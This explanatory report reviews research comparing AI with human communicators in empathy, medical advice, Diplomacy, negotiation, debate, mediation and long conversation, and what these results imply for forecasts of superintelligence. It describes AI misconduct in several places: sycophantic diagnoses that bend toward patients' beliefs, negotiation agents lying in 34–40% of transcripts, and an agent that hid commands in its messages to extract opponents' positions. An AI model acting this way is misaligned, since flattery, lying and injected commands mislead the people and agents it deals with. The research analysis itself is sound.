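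People's opinion of a message also depends on who they think wrote it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which AI wrote all the replies and the researchers randomly labelled them as human or AI. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found the same pattern for medical advice, which scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy and 0.28 higher for reliability when it was labelled as human. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the "human" advice would beat a random rating of the "AI" advice about 58% of the time, so the effect is modest. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI did no better than advice labelled as AI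 alone. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a study in which AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human replies did. When the replies were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard by both. Knowing that a reply came from AI made people feel less heard, which roughly offset the benefit of its better wording.

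Whether the label effect is a bias depends on the question. If we want to know who writes the more comforting message, the label biases the result and a tester should hide it. But part of the comfort in a friend's message is that the friend took the trouble to write it. It's reasonable to value this, and an honestly labelled machine can't offer it, however well it writes. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants could choose where to get empathy, and they chose people. So AI could write more comforting messages than most humans and still be worse at comforting someone who knows it's an AI.

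Labeling an adviser as AI can also make its advice worse. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which patients who believed they were talking to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were talking to a physician. The chatbot then has less information to base its advice on, much as in the Oxford trial.

### Tests of emotional intelligence

Some psychologists measure emotional skills with tests that have right and wrong answers. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports the results of giving five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81% correct, while people had averaged 56% in the tests' original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for the tests, which the researchers tried on 467 people.

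The gap is large, but the comparison is with average test-takers, and a therapist or crisis counsellor might score much higher. Choosing the best response from a written description is also easier than noticing that somebody on a call has gone quiet. When Nagda and colleagues tested AMIE on short recordings, it scored only 29% on recognising a person's emotional state and whether their expression matched their mood. Sometimes it identified a problem but did not act on it. The Oxford models likewise had the right answers but failed to communicate them, so a high score on a written test is weak evidence of skill with an actual person.

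### Feeling better and getting better

Rated empathy, felt support and improved health can each change without the others. AI's lead over professionals is clearest in rated empathy. For felt support, the closest test against professionals is probably the actors' ratings of AMIE and the physicians, which were about equal. However, the actors had no real troubles that they needed support with. None of the studies of empathy measured whether anyone's health improved.

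A trial can measure how well a therapy chatbot helps people, for instance by scoring their symptoms of depression before treatment and again some weeks later. If patients who use the chatbot do better than patients on a waiting list, the trial is evidence that the chatbot beats no treatment, which would be valuable where therapists are scarce or expensive. To claim that the chatbot is better than a therapist, the researchers would have to assign some of the patients to a skilled therapist.

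Even a good result might have little to do with what the chatbot says. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation and benefited whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. Some of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words. A trial could test this by asking another group to write about their feelings and giving them either no reply or bland replies that only invite them to continue. If this group improved as much as the chatbot's patients, that would cast doubt on the chatbot's skill at comforting people, even though its patients had benefited.

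### Agreeing too much

Ratings become especially unreliable when a system can raise them by agreeing with people, which researchers call sycophancy. A man convinced that his chest pain is stress could easily give a better score on the day to an adviser who agrees, and may seem kind and attentive, than to one who sends him to hospital and may seem alarmist. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, so training can reward sycophancy. Some participants in the Oxford trial invited it by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

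*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a way to test how far a diagnosis shifts towards what the patient believes. One language model plays a patient with a belief about the illness, and the researchers can vary how strongly the patient holds it. Nine models take turns as the clinician. They include the model that plays the patient, as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two very widely used assistants. Because the same model always plays the patient, differences in how far the diagnosis shifts must come largely from the clinician models.

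This design can show that agreeing with a patient makes advice worse, but because the patient is simulated, it can't show whether real patients would like that advice better. To find out, a study would have to record both the patient's rating and the correctness of the advice in the same conversations, ideally with human doctors as a comparison. Doctors want to be liked, and some presumably also give in to patients who insist on antibiotics. A chatbot that flattered patients less than doctors do would be a better adviser in this respect, but patients might well rate it lower.

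## How do AI systems fare in negotiation, debate, mediation and long conversation?

The case for superhuman AI is weaker in these four tasks than in one-to-one persuasion, mostly because few tests have included highly skilled people. In negotiation, a leading model has matched or beaten trained business students, but not professionals. A debating system has won simulated rounds judged by another AI model, and an AI mediator has written statements that people preferred to those of human mediators. In long conversations, models do worse when a user's instructions arrive bit by bit, but the main study doesn't show whether people would do better.

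### Planning and talking in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for key territories, called supply centres, on a map of Europe before the First World War. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, but their promises aren't binding, and then everyone moves at once. The players start about equal, so they need allies to get ahead, and they usually have to betray those allies eventually.

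Cicero, built by Meta to play Diplomacy, combined a planner with a language model. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. They labelled each message with the moves it implied for the sender and the recipient, so the model learned to write messages that fitted a given pair of moves. During a game, the planner chose the moves and the language model wrote messages to fit them. The planner recalculated every time Cicero sent or received a message. Filters then discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

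To predict what another player would do, the planner weighed what people usually do after such a conversation against what would benefit that player most. At each step of the calculation, it gave every possible action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a typical human would choose action a, given the board and the conversation so far, Q(a) is the action's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows typical human behavior. Suppose that after a friendly chat people keep the peace 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. If attacking is worth λ more than keeping the peace, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 40%, and if it is worth 3λ more, to 83%. So Cicero used what people told it to predict their actions, but gave a promise less weight when the speaker had a lot to gain by breaking it.

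Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it came second, which is an excellent result but still behind one other player.

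The ranking also doesn't show how much of the success came from talking. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these messages were unrestricted, limited to moves, or taken at random from old games. The better kind of real message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

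Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The result still suggests that Cicero was the stronger player, and the opponents included some top players.

Cicero was less impressive at persuasion. The researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and counted an attempt as successful when a player dropped part of the plan and made a move somebody else had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

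This may be partly because people distrusted it. They knew some of their opponents were bots, and they got good at spotting them. They thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as people did, according to the researchers' software. Players may also have been wary of helping an opponent that usually wins. Even so, Cicero was better than people at winning the game but worse at persuading other players. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its weakness at persuasion is weak evidence of what a system built today could do.

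### Bargaining over prices and jobs

More recent studies mostly use general language models and simpler negotiations, such as haggling over a price. In the largest, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition from MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. (*PNAS* published the final version in 2026.)

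Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but claimed less value in each. The agent with the best combined results was instructed to prepare at length by working out its priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. Another agent claimed the most value by hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, but their ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%.

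A competition like this shows which instructions work best for one model, but not whether the model negotiates better than people. The hidden commands wouldn't have worked on a human. In a separate part of the study, 259 people took part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents, but the first version of the paper doesn't use these results to rank people against AI.

MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. Their use is weak evidence that the agents negotiate well, because a company can save money with a mediocre negotiator that costs almost nothing. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart adopted its system for contracts that human negotiators couldn't feasibly have handled one by one.

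In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared AI with students at the end of MBA negotiation courses at an elite American business school. They scored each deal by how much more each side got than it would have by walking away. If a seller could get $400,000 elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $500,000, any deal between them creates a "pie" of $100,000. At a price of $470,000, the seller gets 70% of it.

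When two sides negotiate only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, but with several issues they can increase their combined gain by trading concessions. For example, a candidate who cares mostly about location can accept the starting date the employer wants in return for the location they prefer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with negotiations over a job offer. Pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible combined gain on average, and pairs of GPT-5 copies achieved 96.0%. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%), did worse than the students.

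GPT-5's lead here is smaller than it looks. The students' results had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, so if they follow a bell curve, about one in six student pairs did better than GPT-5's average. Two copies of the same model may also communicate more easily with each other than two strangers do, and neither copy would have that advantage with a human.

Students also negotiated against GPT-5. In 89 completed sessions of a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took the larger share. The students were always the sellers, though, so GPT-5 may have done better because the scenario favoured the buyer. In 55 completed sessions of a job offer negotiation with several issues, neither side did clearly better. This time the researchers assigned the roles at random, and the students had just had a lesson on this kind of negotiation. Either change might explain why GPT-5 no longer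 had a clear lead.

Several other studies suggest that negotiation is a patchy skill for language models:

- *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with leading language models in bargaining games. Groups of people and groups of models gained about the same in total, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people made bolder offers and more of them failed. Programs written specially for the game gained more than either.
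- Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models with information about the other side's preferences understood them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.
- In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people bargaining over a price settled halfway between the two sides' limits, at $230,000. Two small OpenAI models tended towards the seller's minimum of $225,000 even when they were the seller, and models acting as sellers often revealed that minimum early on.

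The failure that Cosentino and colleagues describe seems fixable. Zhu and colleagues also tested models with extra software that tracked what the other side wanted and planned each round. The software helped weaker models a lot, and none that used it did significantly worse than the students. It made little difference to the strongest models, perhaps because they already plan well enough.

These tests also end when the deal is done. Zhu and colleagues had a model check the transcripts for lies and found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2. Lying may help in a single negotiation with a student, but a union leader or a diplomat has to face the same people again next year. The evidence therefore shows that a leading model does as well as trained students, or somewhat better, in short text negotiations with a stranger. It doesn't cover the best human negotiators or negotiations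 in which reputation matters.

### Formal debate

IBM's Project Debater, which its developers described in a 2021 paper, searched a huge collection of text for claims about a topic, grouped them into themes and delivered short speeches. In its best-known public debate, in 2019, it faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan, and the audience moved towards his side.

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, criticise Project Debater for using a short, simplified format. Their system, DeepDebater, takes part in American policy debate, in which two teams give eight speeches and support nearly every claim with a quotation from a published source. Groups of AI agents draft each argument, search over three million quotations that students have used in tournaments, and criticise one another's work. They write each new speech to take account of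 everything said so far.

DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated debates, but no human debater took part. The human contribution was an opening speech for one side, and nobody was there to defend it when DeepDebater attacked. With only 20 debates, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

The judge was a version of Google's Gemini. When Claude and GPT-4.1 judged the same debates, they gave DeepDebater win rates of 80% and 83%. The second figure is odd, because a win rate over 20 debates should be a multiple of 5%. Agreement between the three judges makes it less likely that one model's bias decided the result, but all three may favour dense, well-organised text of the kind that language models write.

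Five experienced coaches compared three of DeepDebater's arguments with three written by humans, without knowing the source of each. The researchers repeated this three times. The coaches rated DeepDebater's arguments higher for quality (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5), accuracy and how faithfully they summarised the evidence. But the researchers picked the human arguments at random from a collection of high school and college material, rather than from the work of champions. Preparing a good argument is also only part of debating, because a debater has to answer an opponent's unexpected reply within minutes.

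In competitive debate, a judge decides which team argued better under the rules, so Roush and colleagues didn't measure whether anybody changed their mind, despite the word "superpersuasive" in their paper's title. In policy debate, a team that fails to answer an argument has usually conceded it, even if the argument was weak. An ordinary listener might ignore the weak argument or dislike the winner for talking fast. In the experiments that compared elite debaters with chatbots, each tried to change a listener's mind, with no opponent or judge, so a chatbot's win there doesn't show that AI would win a debate.

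Nobody has adequately tested whether current AI can beat the best human debaters, but it would be fairly easy to do. DeepDebater already lets people take the place of either team, so its developers could invite a championship team and have experienced judges decide from written transcripts, without knowing which side was human. They could also poll an audience before and after the debate.

### Drafting common ground

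A mediator has to find something that people with opposing views can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), published in *Science*, tested an AI mediator known as the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in rounds:

- Each member of a group writes down their opinion on a question about society or politics.
- The system uses these opinions to draft a statement that the whole group might endorse.
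- The members criticise the draft.
- The system writes a revised statement that takes the criticisms into account.

According to the summary that The Living Library reprints, the researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval. They used repeated rounds of data from people, with both examples and a model that predicted people's ratings.

The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues also report that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after members had simply read one another's opinions. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that seeing others' opinions was enough to bring people closer together.

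The result is good evidence that the system was better than the human mediators at drafting group statements. How much this shows depends on who the mediators were, since beating professional labour mediators would mean much more than beating volunteers. The system also had a fairly clear target, because it was trained to win approval, which is what the test measured. But a statement can win approval by being vague. A group that disagrees about taxes might all approve of "We should fund the health service properly" and be no closer to a decision.

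Mediators also do much that this study didn't test. They persuade angry people to stay in the room, talk to each side in private, and notice when somebody has agreed only because they are tired. Two later commentaries raise related doubts without repeating the experiment. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, not replace them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that the system could involve more people and treat them more equally, but concludes that it still needs practical and theoretical advances. No adequate test has compared AI with the best humans at mediation as a whole, as opposed to drafting.

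### When instructions arrive bit by bit

People rarely say everything they want in their first message. Someone might ask a chatbot to plan a dinner, then mention that two guests are vegetarian, and then that the oven is broken. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of writing task, including some in which simulated users revealed the instructions over several turns. On average, the models did 39% worse than when they received all the instructions at once. (A figure in the paper puts the drop at 35%.)

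The models lost some aptitude, which is roughly their performance at their best. They lost far more reliability, so the same model could do a task well in one conversation and badly in the next. Laban and colleagues found that when a model makes a mistake in a conversation, it doesn't recover. In the dinner example, it might propose roast lamb after the first message and then keep adjusting that menu when it should start again.

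Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models are capable of the tasks but fail because of a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They also report a method that significantly reduces the loss, which could help improve the models. But working out what somebody means from an incomplete message is a large part of communicating well, so "a breakdown in interaction" is still a communication failure.

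The 39% figure comes from models available in early 2025. Current models may do much better, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), a paper on how a conversation's history affects a model's later answers, cites several proposed remedies. One resets the conversation when the model becomes too uncertain, and another rewards the model in training for holding back an answer.

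Good listeners often ask for missing information. The Fitbit study of symptom-checking agents found that asking helps models too. Laban and colleagues may have measured a loss partly because models did not ask, since a model that answers too early has to guess the missing information.

Laban and colleagues compared each model with itself, so their results don't show that models do worse than people. People also get attached to a first draft and may be just as reluctant to start again. A tester could compare the two by giving an experienced human assistant the same instructions in the same order, then recording the quality of the final work and the number of questions asked. Without that comparison, there is no adequate test of whether AI follows a long conversation better or worse than people.

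### Speaking in turn and remembering

Spoken conversation also requires good timing. People usually reply within a fraction of a second, by predicting when the speaker will finish. Google's medical AI outscored physicians on communication in video consultations despite an average delay of 2.6 seconds, so a pause of this length does little harm in an interview, where each side waits for the other. In a lively meeting, somebody else would have started talking by then, and the AI would also struggle to transcribe overlapping voices. The medical result is therefore evidence of a lead over ordinary physicians in orderly two-person consultations, but not in group conversation.

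Memory matters more when a conversation continues over weeks or months. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a chat system has to save notes or old messages and give them to the model again. This can work better than human memory for facts such as a birthday, but working out which of a thousand old remarks matters today is harder. Even within a single game, Cicero's planner accounted only for how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not for how it might affect a relationship later.

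To test skill in long conversation fairly, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI or an excellent human coach for a year, then check whether they had reached their goals and whether the AI or coach remembered what they said in the first month. The studies of negotiation, debate and mediation are much too short to test this, since each ends after a single session.

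## What would superhuman communication tell forecasters about general superintelligence?

In October 2023 Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023). If he is right, superhuman persuasion would be weak evidence that general superintelligence is close, because a long gap would separate the two. But some people expect persuasion to be one of the last human skills that AI surpasses, in which case it would be strong evidence.

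### Scoring Altman's prediction

Altman predicted that AI would be "capable of" superhuman persuasion "well before" it became superhuman in general, so the prediction fails if general superintelligence comes first or follows closely. He didn't define "superhuman" or say how long "well before" is. Because he wrote "capable of", success in an experiment should count even if no campaign can make use of it.

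The first event in Altman's prediction has arguably happened. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat champion debaters in text chat, but only tied with them when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. If the unrestricted result counts, the first event happened around 2026. Altman would then be wrong about "well before" if general superintelligence arrived in 2027, and clearly right if it arrived in 2040. For now, forecasters can score only whether the first event has happened, not how far ahead of general superintelligence it came.

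Anyone who believes that superintelligence already exists should count Altman's prediction, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, as wrong. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in which 5.9%, or about six people, said that superintelligence exists and 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence does. Noah Smith would agree with the six, and his essay came out before the results with the debaters. On the usual definition of superintelligence they are wrong, and Altman's prediction is still open.

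Altman's concern has since shifted slightly, and he now worries more about accidental AI persuasion than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could accidentally shift opinion with only ordinary persuasive skill, so evidence of such a shift wouldn't settle the prediction.

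### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has helped run a series of surveys in which AI researchers predict when machines will reach various milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which collected answers from 352 researchers. A few dozen of them, chosen at random, made predictions for each milestone. The third column gives the year by which they thought the milestone had an even chance of being feasible.

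| Milestone | Standard | Even chance by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A fluent but untrained bilingual, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 2024 | Probably met on time |
| Transcription | A typical human, with varied accents and a noisy background | 2024 | Met for clearly read English by 2026; doubtful for some accents |
| Telephone banking | Human operators, without annoying customers more than they do | 2024 | Unclear |
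| School history essay | High grades, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Probably met around 2023 |
| Bestselling fiction | Good enough for the New York Times list | 2049 | No known case |

Translation systems were already close to professionals on some news text in 2019, and an untrained bilingual is much easier to beat. Morris and colleagues judged in 2023 that language models were at least as good as the median skilled adult at writing short essays. Earning a high grade may take more skill than that, so the date is approximate. For telephone banking, the nearest evidence is that Google's medical AI outscored physicians in spoken consultations in 2026, but the patients were played by actors, who are a different audience from customers who have lost a bank card.

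The bestseller forecast is the hardest to score because the researchers surveyed were predicting feasibility. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. An AI could therefore write well enough to make the bestseller list without ever appearing on it, and sales also depend heavily on fame and marketing. The forecast from that round's 2,778 respondents put a bestseller no more than ten years away, at least 16 years earlier than the 2016 forecast.

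Some of these forecasts come from very few people. One table in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, lists nine researchers' forecasts for human-level translation, ranging from 1 to 200 years away. It lists only one forecast for the bestseller, 70 years.

The forecasts for communication still look better than those for mathematics. In 2016 respondents expected AI to produce publishable mathematics on its own by about 2059, a decade after they expected it to write a bestseller, and in 2023 respondents still said 2045. Noahpinion reports that an AI model has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The milestone requires AI to do such work routinely, so one result doesn't meet it, but 2059 now looks far too late. A forecaster who saw translation coming and assumed that mathematics would take another 35 years would have been badly wrong.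 This is some evidence that success with language foreshadows success elsewhere. But mathematicians write their results down, so a model can learn mathematics from text much as it learns language. That doesn't help with installing the wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents expected to take AI another 17 years.

The same surveys cover "high-level machine intelligence", which is close to general superintelligence. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast year for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 2042 for the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024.

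Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by 13 years, but the dates for 32 individual tasks moved by only one year on average. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. Perhaps talking to a chatbot changed researchers' sense of how close general intelligence was without changing their view of any particular task much, although the surveys don't show why people changed their minds. Wording matters even more. When respondents in 2023 were asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later. Forecasts this sensitive to wording are a poor way to judge what one persuasion result means.

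### Bets on passing for human

Other forecasts concern conversation directly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules much stricter than those of Jones and Bergen's five-minute test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. At least two judges must take the computer for a human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

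If a computer imitated people so well that the judges ranked the candidates at random, it would have only a 9 in 16 (56%) chance of passing the ranking test in each trial. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many the computer has to pass. In a three-trial session, its chance of passing the ranking test would be 92% if it has to pass only one trial and 18% if it has to pass all three.

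One case has already depended on the details of the test. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled enough judges for its promoters to announce that it had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor didn't have to pay out on his bet because the conversations lasted only five minutes and the program had to fool only 30% of the judges.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus think Kurzweil will probably win. In October 2025, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85% on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. That month, the median date on a similar question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. That test requires at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, who are all trying to stop it from passing. The date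 had been December 2028 in February 2025, so it moved five months later in the year that Jones and Bergen reported their result. Forecasters evidently didn't think that five minutes of small talk brought the long test any closer.

Another Metaculus question asks how long after a "silver" Turing test, conducted in text, general AI will arrive. The median was 1.33 years, from only 41 forecasters. This short gap is weaker evidence that conversation gives early warning of general AI than it appears, because some of the link is true by definition. Metaculus includes conversation in its definition of general AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) points out that the silver test is one of four conditions for "weakly general AI", and argues that it is the hardest. The stricter question on the "first general AI system", whose rules Mantic reproduces, requires a two-hour test with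 images and audio as well as general robotic abilities. Passing the conversation test removes one of the obstacles in these definitions, but is little evidence of robotic ability.

### Should persuasion come late?

One argument for treating superhuman persuasion as a sign of general superintelligence comes from evolution. People who could win others over had more allies and probably more children, so natural selection acted on this skill for a very long time, while it hardly acted on algebra. Machines should therefore overtake people at mathematics and programming long before they do at persuasion. If they have already overtaken us at persuasion, there can't be many skills left at which humans are better.

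The problem with the argument's premise is that evolution didn't prepare anyone for the contest AI won, which was persuading strangers by text about the state pension age. Our ancestors persuaded people they knew, face to face, with a reputation to protect. Selection also favored listeners who weren't easily talked into things. A better test of the evolved skill would compare a machine with a friend or a village elder at persuading someone in person, over months.

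How much early success should change a forecast depends on how surprising it is. Suppose a forecaster gives general superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Someone who accepts the evolutionary argument might have expected to see superhuman persuasion by now with a probability of 60% if superintelligence is that near, and 15% if it isn't. After seeing it, the forecaster should raise the 20% to

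(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

Someone who agrees with Altman expected persuasion to come early in any case, with probabilities of perhaps 80% and 60%. The same evidence then raises 20% only to 25%. All these numbers are invented, but they show how sensible people can disagree about what the same experiment means. Altman's side seems to have the better case, because the AI won by writing more, and that never looked like the hard part of persuasion for a machine.

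### Are people already near the limit?

Smith suggests that AI may never get much better than the most thoughtful people at judgement and conversation, because people are already close to the best possible. His example in Asia Times is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart, normal man when discussing where to have lunch. The example is weak because Tao has spent his life on mathematics, and a restaurant critic would presumably be much better than him at choosing where to eat.

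Noahpinion quotes better arguments that intelligence has limits. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", because further work barely changes a ball that is already nearly a sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real tasks involve errors nobody can remove, because the outcome is partly random. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. Persuasion plausibly has a similar limit. What convinces a particular listener depends on memories and moods that no speaker can see, and some people have good reasons not to change their minds.

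The tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI is consistent with a ceiling, but also with AI passing the human level as it continues to improve. Researchers could tell the two apart by repeating the matched contest with each new generation of models. If the score stayed level for several generations while the models kept improving at mathematics, Smith's idea would look much stronger. If a few people do far better than the average debater, a tie with the average is also no sign of a limit.

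If there is a ceiling, superhuman communication in Smith's sense would come only from speed, memory and the ability to run many copies. He thinks these could still transform the economy. So forecasters need to know whether an advantage in speed carries over from persuasion to other fields.

It does where somebody can check the results cheaply. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

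1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 95% for 300 attempts. With a reliable way to recognise the successful one, a fast system solves the problem. Without one, it has 300 answers and no idea which to use, and picking at random leaves it at 1%. Mathematics is a good fit, and Tao describes AI as sweeping through a thousand open problems to find the dozen easiest. Smith's other examples mostly fit as well. He imagines AI watching a factory's workers through sensors and suggesting hundreds of small changes to the process, and this works only if the factory can quickly measure which changes helped.

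Speed helped in the persuasion experiments for a different reason. Listeners' opinions responded to the number of claims, so nobody had to pick out the one right argument. Few other tasks work this way. Tripling the length of a bridge design doesn't make the bridge safer, and a drug trial takes as long as the patients take to recover. The win over the debaters therefore adds little to forecasters' existing knowledge that computers are fast.

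### Other tasks that are hard to check

Tadepalli draws a more pessimistic lesson. He thinks the most important question about AI today is whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will extend to "fuzzy" ones, where quality is hard to evaluate. Persuasion is a rare fuzzy task for which we have both laboratory scores and real-world results. Because the scores were high but he sees no effect in politics, he suspects that high scores on other fuzzy tasks, such as AI research, may also mean less than they seem to.

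Whether the gap in persuasion will also appear in research depends on its cause. Campaign chatbots failed mainly because voters didn't reply to them. An AI research assistant probably won't have this problem, because the laboratory that runs it will read what it writes.

Scores on fuzzy tasks may still overstate what an AI can do when the tester has done part of the job. The experimenters had already done the hardest part of a canvasser's job by supplying a willing listener. Medical tests do something similar when they give a chatbot a complete description of the symptoms. Tests of AI research may likewise supply a well-chosen problem and a clear measure of success, although choosing the problem is much of what a good scientist does. For any score on a fuzzy task, forecasters should ask which part of the job the tester did for the machine. The canvassing and medical examples are a reason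 for caution about general superintelligence, but two examples can't show how much lower forecasters should rate an AI's ability than its scores suggest.

### A question that forecasters could score

A usable forecasting question on superhuman persuasion has to fix everything that Altman left open. Here is one that the 2026 experiments could have resolved:

- Task: change strangers' agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, in one text conversation.
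- Conditions: listeners are randomly assigned, and each side writes as fast and as much as it likes.
- Comparison group: debaters who have reached the semifinals of a major international competition, with at least eight hours of paid preparation.
- Margin: the AI's average effect is at least 3 points larger.
- Durability: at least a month later, the AI still leads the experiment's human persuaders by at least 1 point.
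- Deadline: the results are public by 31 December 2026.

The answer is yes. AI led the debaters by 4.6 points, and its lead over the human persuaders who were followed up was 1.5 points months later. Now change the durability clause so that the AI has to keep at least half of its original lead. That lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5, or 27%, so the answer becomes no, although nothing about the AI or the debaters has changed. Several other clauses have the same power:

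| Clause changed | What the data show | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 points at first; 1.5 at follow-up | Yes |
| Half of the lead must remain | 27% remained | No |
| The AI must write at a debater's speed and length | No lead over coached debaters | No |
| The margin must be at least 5 points | 4.6 points | No |
| The results must be public by the end of 2025 | The experiments ran until May 2026 | No |

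Someone could resolve the 5-point version incorrectly even after the data are in. Tadepalli gives AI's lead as "about 5 points", which is fair rounding, but a person relying on his summary would answer yes.

A forecasting site could find out what forecasters think persuasion implies about general superintelligence by asking them for the chance of general superintelligence by 2035 if the persuasion question resolves yes, and the chance if it resolves no. A forecaster who answers 21% and 20% thinks persuasion is almost irrelevant. Believers in the evolutionary argument should give answers that are much further apart. The gap should also be wider for the version of the persuasion question in which the AI has to write like a debater, because a machine could win that version only by choosing its words better than a champion.
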